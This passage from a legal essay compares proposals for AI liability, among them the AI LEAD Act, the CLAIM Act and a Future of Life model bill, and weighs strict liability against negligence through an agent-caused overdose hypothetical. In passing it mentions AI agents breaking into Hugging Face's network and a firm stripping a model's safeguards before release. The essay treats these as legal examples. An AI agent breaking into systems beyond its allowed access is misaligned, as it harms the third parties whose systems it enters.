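The model bill also rules out any defence that the AI acted on its own or acted unexpectedly. California bars only the defence that the AI acted on its own, and a defendant there can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The bill removes foreseeability as a limit on some developers' liability but keeps it for a company that publishes its model for anyone to download. Such a company would be strictly liable for five years, but only for catastrophes that were reasonably foreseeable.

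One overdose would fall far below the threshold, but the bill counts total harm over any twelve months as well as harm from a single event. If the same model caused serious overdoses in 500 children within a year, their families might qualify together. The first family would not know which law applied to it until the other 499 children had been hurt. A threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover disasters that no insurer could pay for, but it is harder to justify to an injured child, whose injury is the same whether or not the total reaches the threshold.

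| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what harm | Fault or other condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Carelessness, a broken warranty, or a dangerous defect | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Damage and losses from hacking | Recklessness for operators, missing precautions for developers | Announced October 2026 |
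| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that agents do to third parties | None | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Harm to third parties | The model's action must be unintended | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes | None | Model text |

### Strict liability, existing law or a shield

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for some AI harms, thinks current law leaves a gap. He told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". The developer may have been careful, the user may have asked for nothing wrong, and the agent cannot owe damages.

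His wider argument is that a developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to consider more ways of preventing it. In a negligence case, a court compares what the developer did with some precaution that the plaintiff has identified. It rarely asks whether the developer should have spent more on inventing safer methods or released the model six months later. The argument works well when applied to developers, who know far more about their models than any plaintiff, but it is weaker for a small firm that rents a model and has little control over how it behaves.

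At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations but also asked Congress for strict liability. LaCasse reports that Ohm would apply it to developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident seriously injures or kills someone, and would let victims sue under the federal hacking law when an agent attacks them. The two positions are compatible because courts can adapt negligence over many years and cases but seldom create a new form of strict liability. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would create one for AI.

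The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, takes the same view. Existing law already covers every kind of AI, can adjust to facts that no legislator foresaw, and does not depend on a definition that may be out of date by the time a bill passes.

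But Bessent's sentence does not describe existing American law, which generally holds creators liable for what they build only if they were careless or the product was defective. Eastland's experts point out that few precedents establish who pays when an agent causes harm. Lawsuits set precedents slowly because parties often settle, as they did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. If the administration means what Bessent said, it should support something closer to Trahan's draft.

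In 2025, by contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI tools, provided the developers publish technical information about the tools. According to NBC News, her office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals are using the tools. The protection would not cover recklessness, deliberate misconduct or self-driving cars.

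In the overdose case, the shield would make the pharmacist's approval something like a statutory superseding cause. Firms A and B might escape liability even if they had carelessly left out obvious checks, as long as they had published the required information and had not been reckless. That reverses the reasoning in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the driver's inattention was one of the dangers of the design. The published information would help a pharmacist who can use it, perhaps by showing that the agent does not check weight against age, but not one who has 400 orders to approve before the end of a shift.

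The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, calls for research into combining several approaches to liability. One sensible combination would hold developers strictly liable when an agent physically injures a stranger and apply negligence to everything else. Strict liability would then cover the victims who had the least say in how anyone used the agent, and courts could still use judgment where the losses are only financial and could be almost unlimited.

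### What a plaintiff would still have to prove

Strict liability simplifies the factual cause requirement but doesn't remove it. If OpenAI were strictly liable for what its agents do, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in, which OpenAI admits. It would not have to show that better monitoring or a longer pause in July would have prevented the break-in.

This simpler test can also make too many firms liable. Firm B's agent calculated the dose correctly from a wrong weight, and there would have been no overdose without the calculation. If B is liable for any harm that its agent factually causes, it is liable here even though the agent calculated correctly. A law that requires a defect, like the European directive, avoids this result because B's correct calculation is not a defect. A law without that requirement needs a substitute, perhaps that the agent did something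 that would be wrong if a person did it. Without one, the firm that trained B's model would be liable too.

Strict liability also does not help when nobody knows what happened. A shareholder who lost money in the flash crash would still have to connect the loss to a particular trader's program, and Adam Raine's parents would still have to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. Presumptions like the European ones are more useful in such cases because they deal with missing evidence.

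Courts also limit strict liability to harm from the danger that justifies it. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Company* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Anyone who uses explosives is strictly liable for damage from flying rocks and collapsing walls, but the Supreme Court of Washington denied the farmer recovery because the risk of frightening mink is not why the law treats blasting as unusually dangerous. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and an engineer called in to repair it were hurt in an ordinary car crash on the way, a court would have to decide whether the crash resulted from the danger that justified strict liability for the agent. This limit would matter more under strict liability because claimants would not have to prove carelessness.

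Section 522 of the second Restatement keeps someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable even when another person's unexpected carelessness contributes to the harm, but it does not extend to deliberate acts. A legislature that wants developers to be liable for what thieves do with their models therefore has to say so explicitly, as article 13 does for defective products in Europe.

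The defendants would still argue about their shares. *Benavides* was a strict liability case, and the jury nevertheless divided the fault between Tesla and the driver. The Future of Life Institute would make all the developers in a chain jointly liable and divide the cost by each one's "proximate causal contribution". But courts normally treat proximate cause as a yes-or-no question, so it is hard to see how a jury would turn it into a percentage. Suppose one company trains a model with good safeguards, and another removes them and releases the result, which then causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe would not have happened without both companies, so a purely causal division would charge each half. Most juries would want to charge nearly all the cost to the company that removed the safeguards, but to do that they would have to consider fault.
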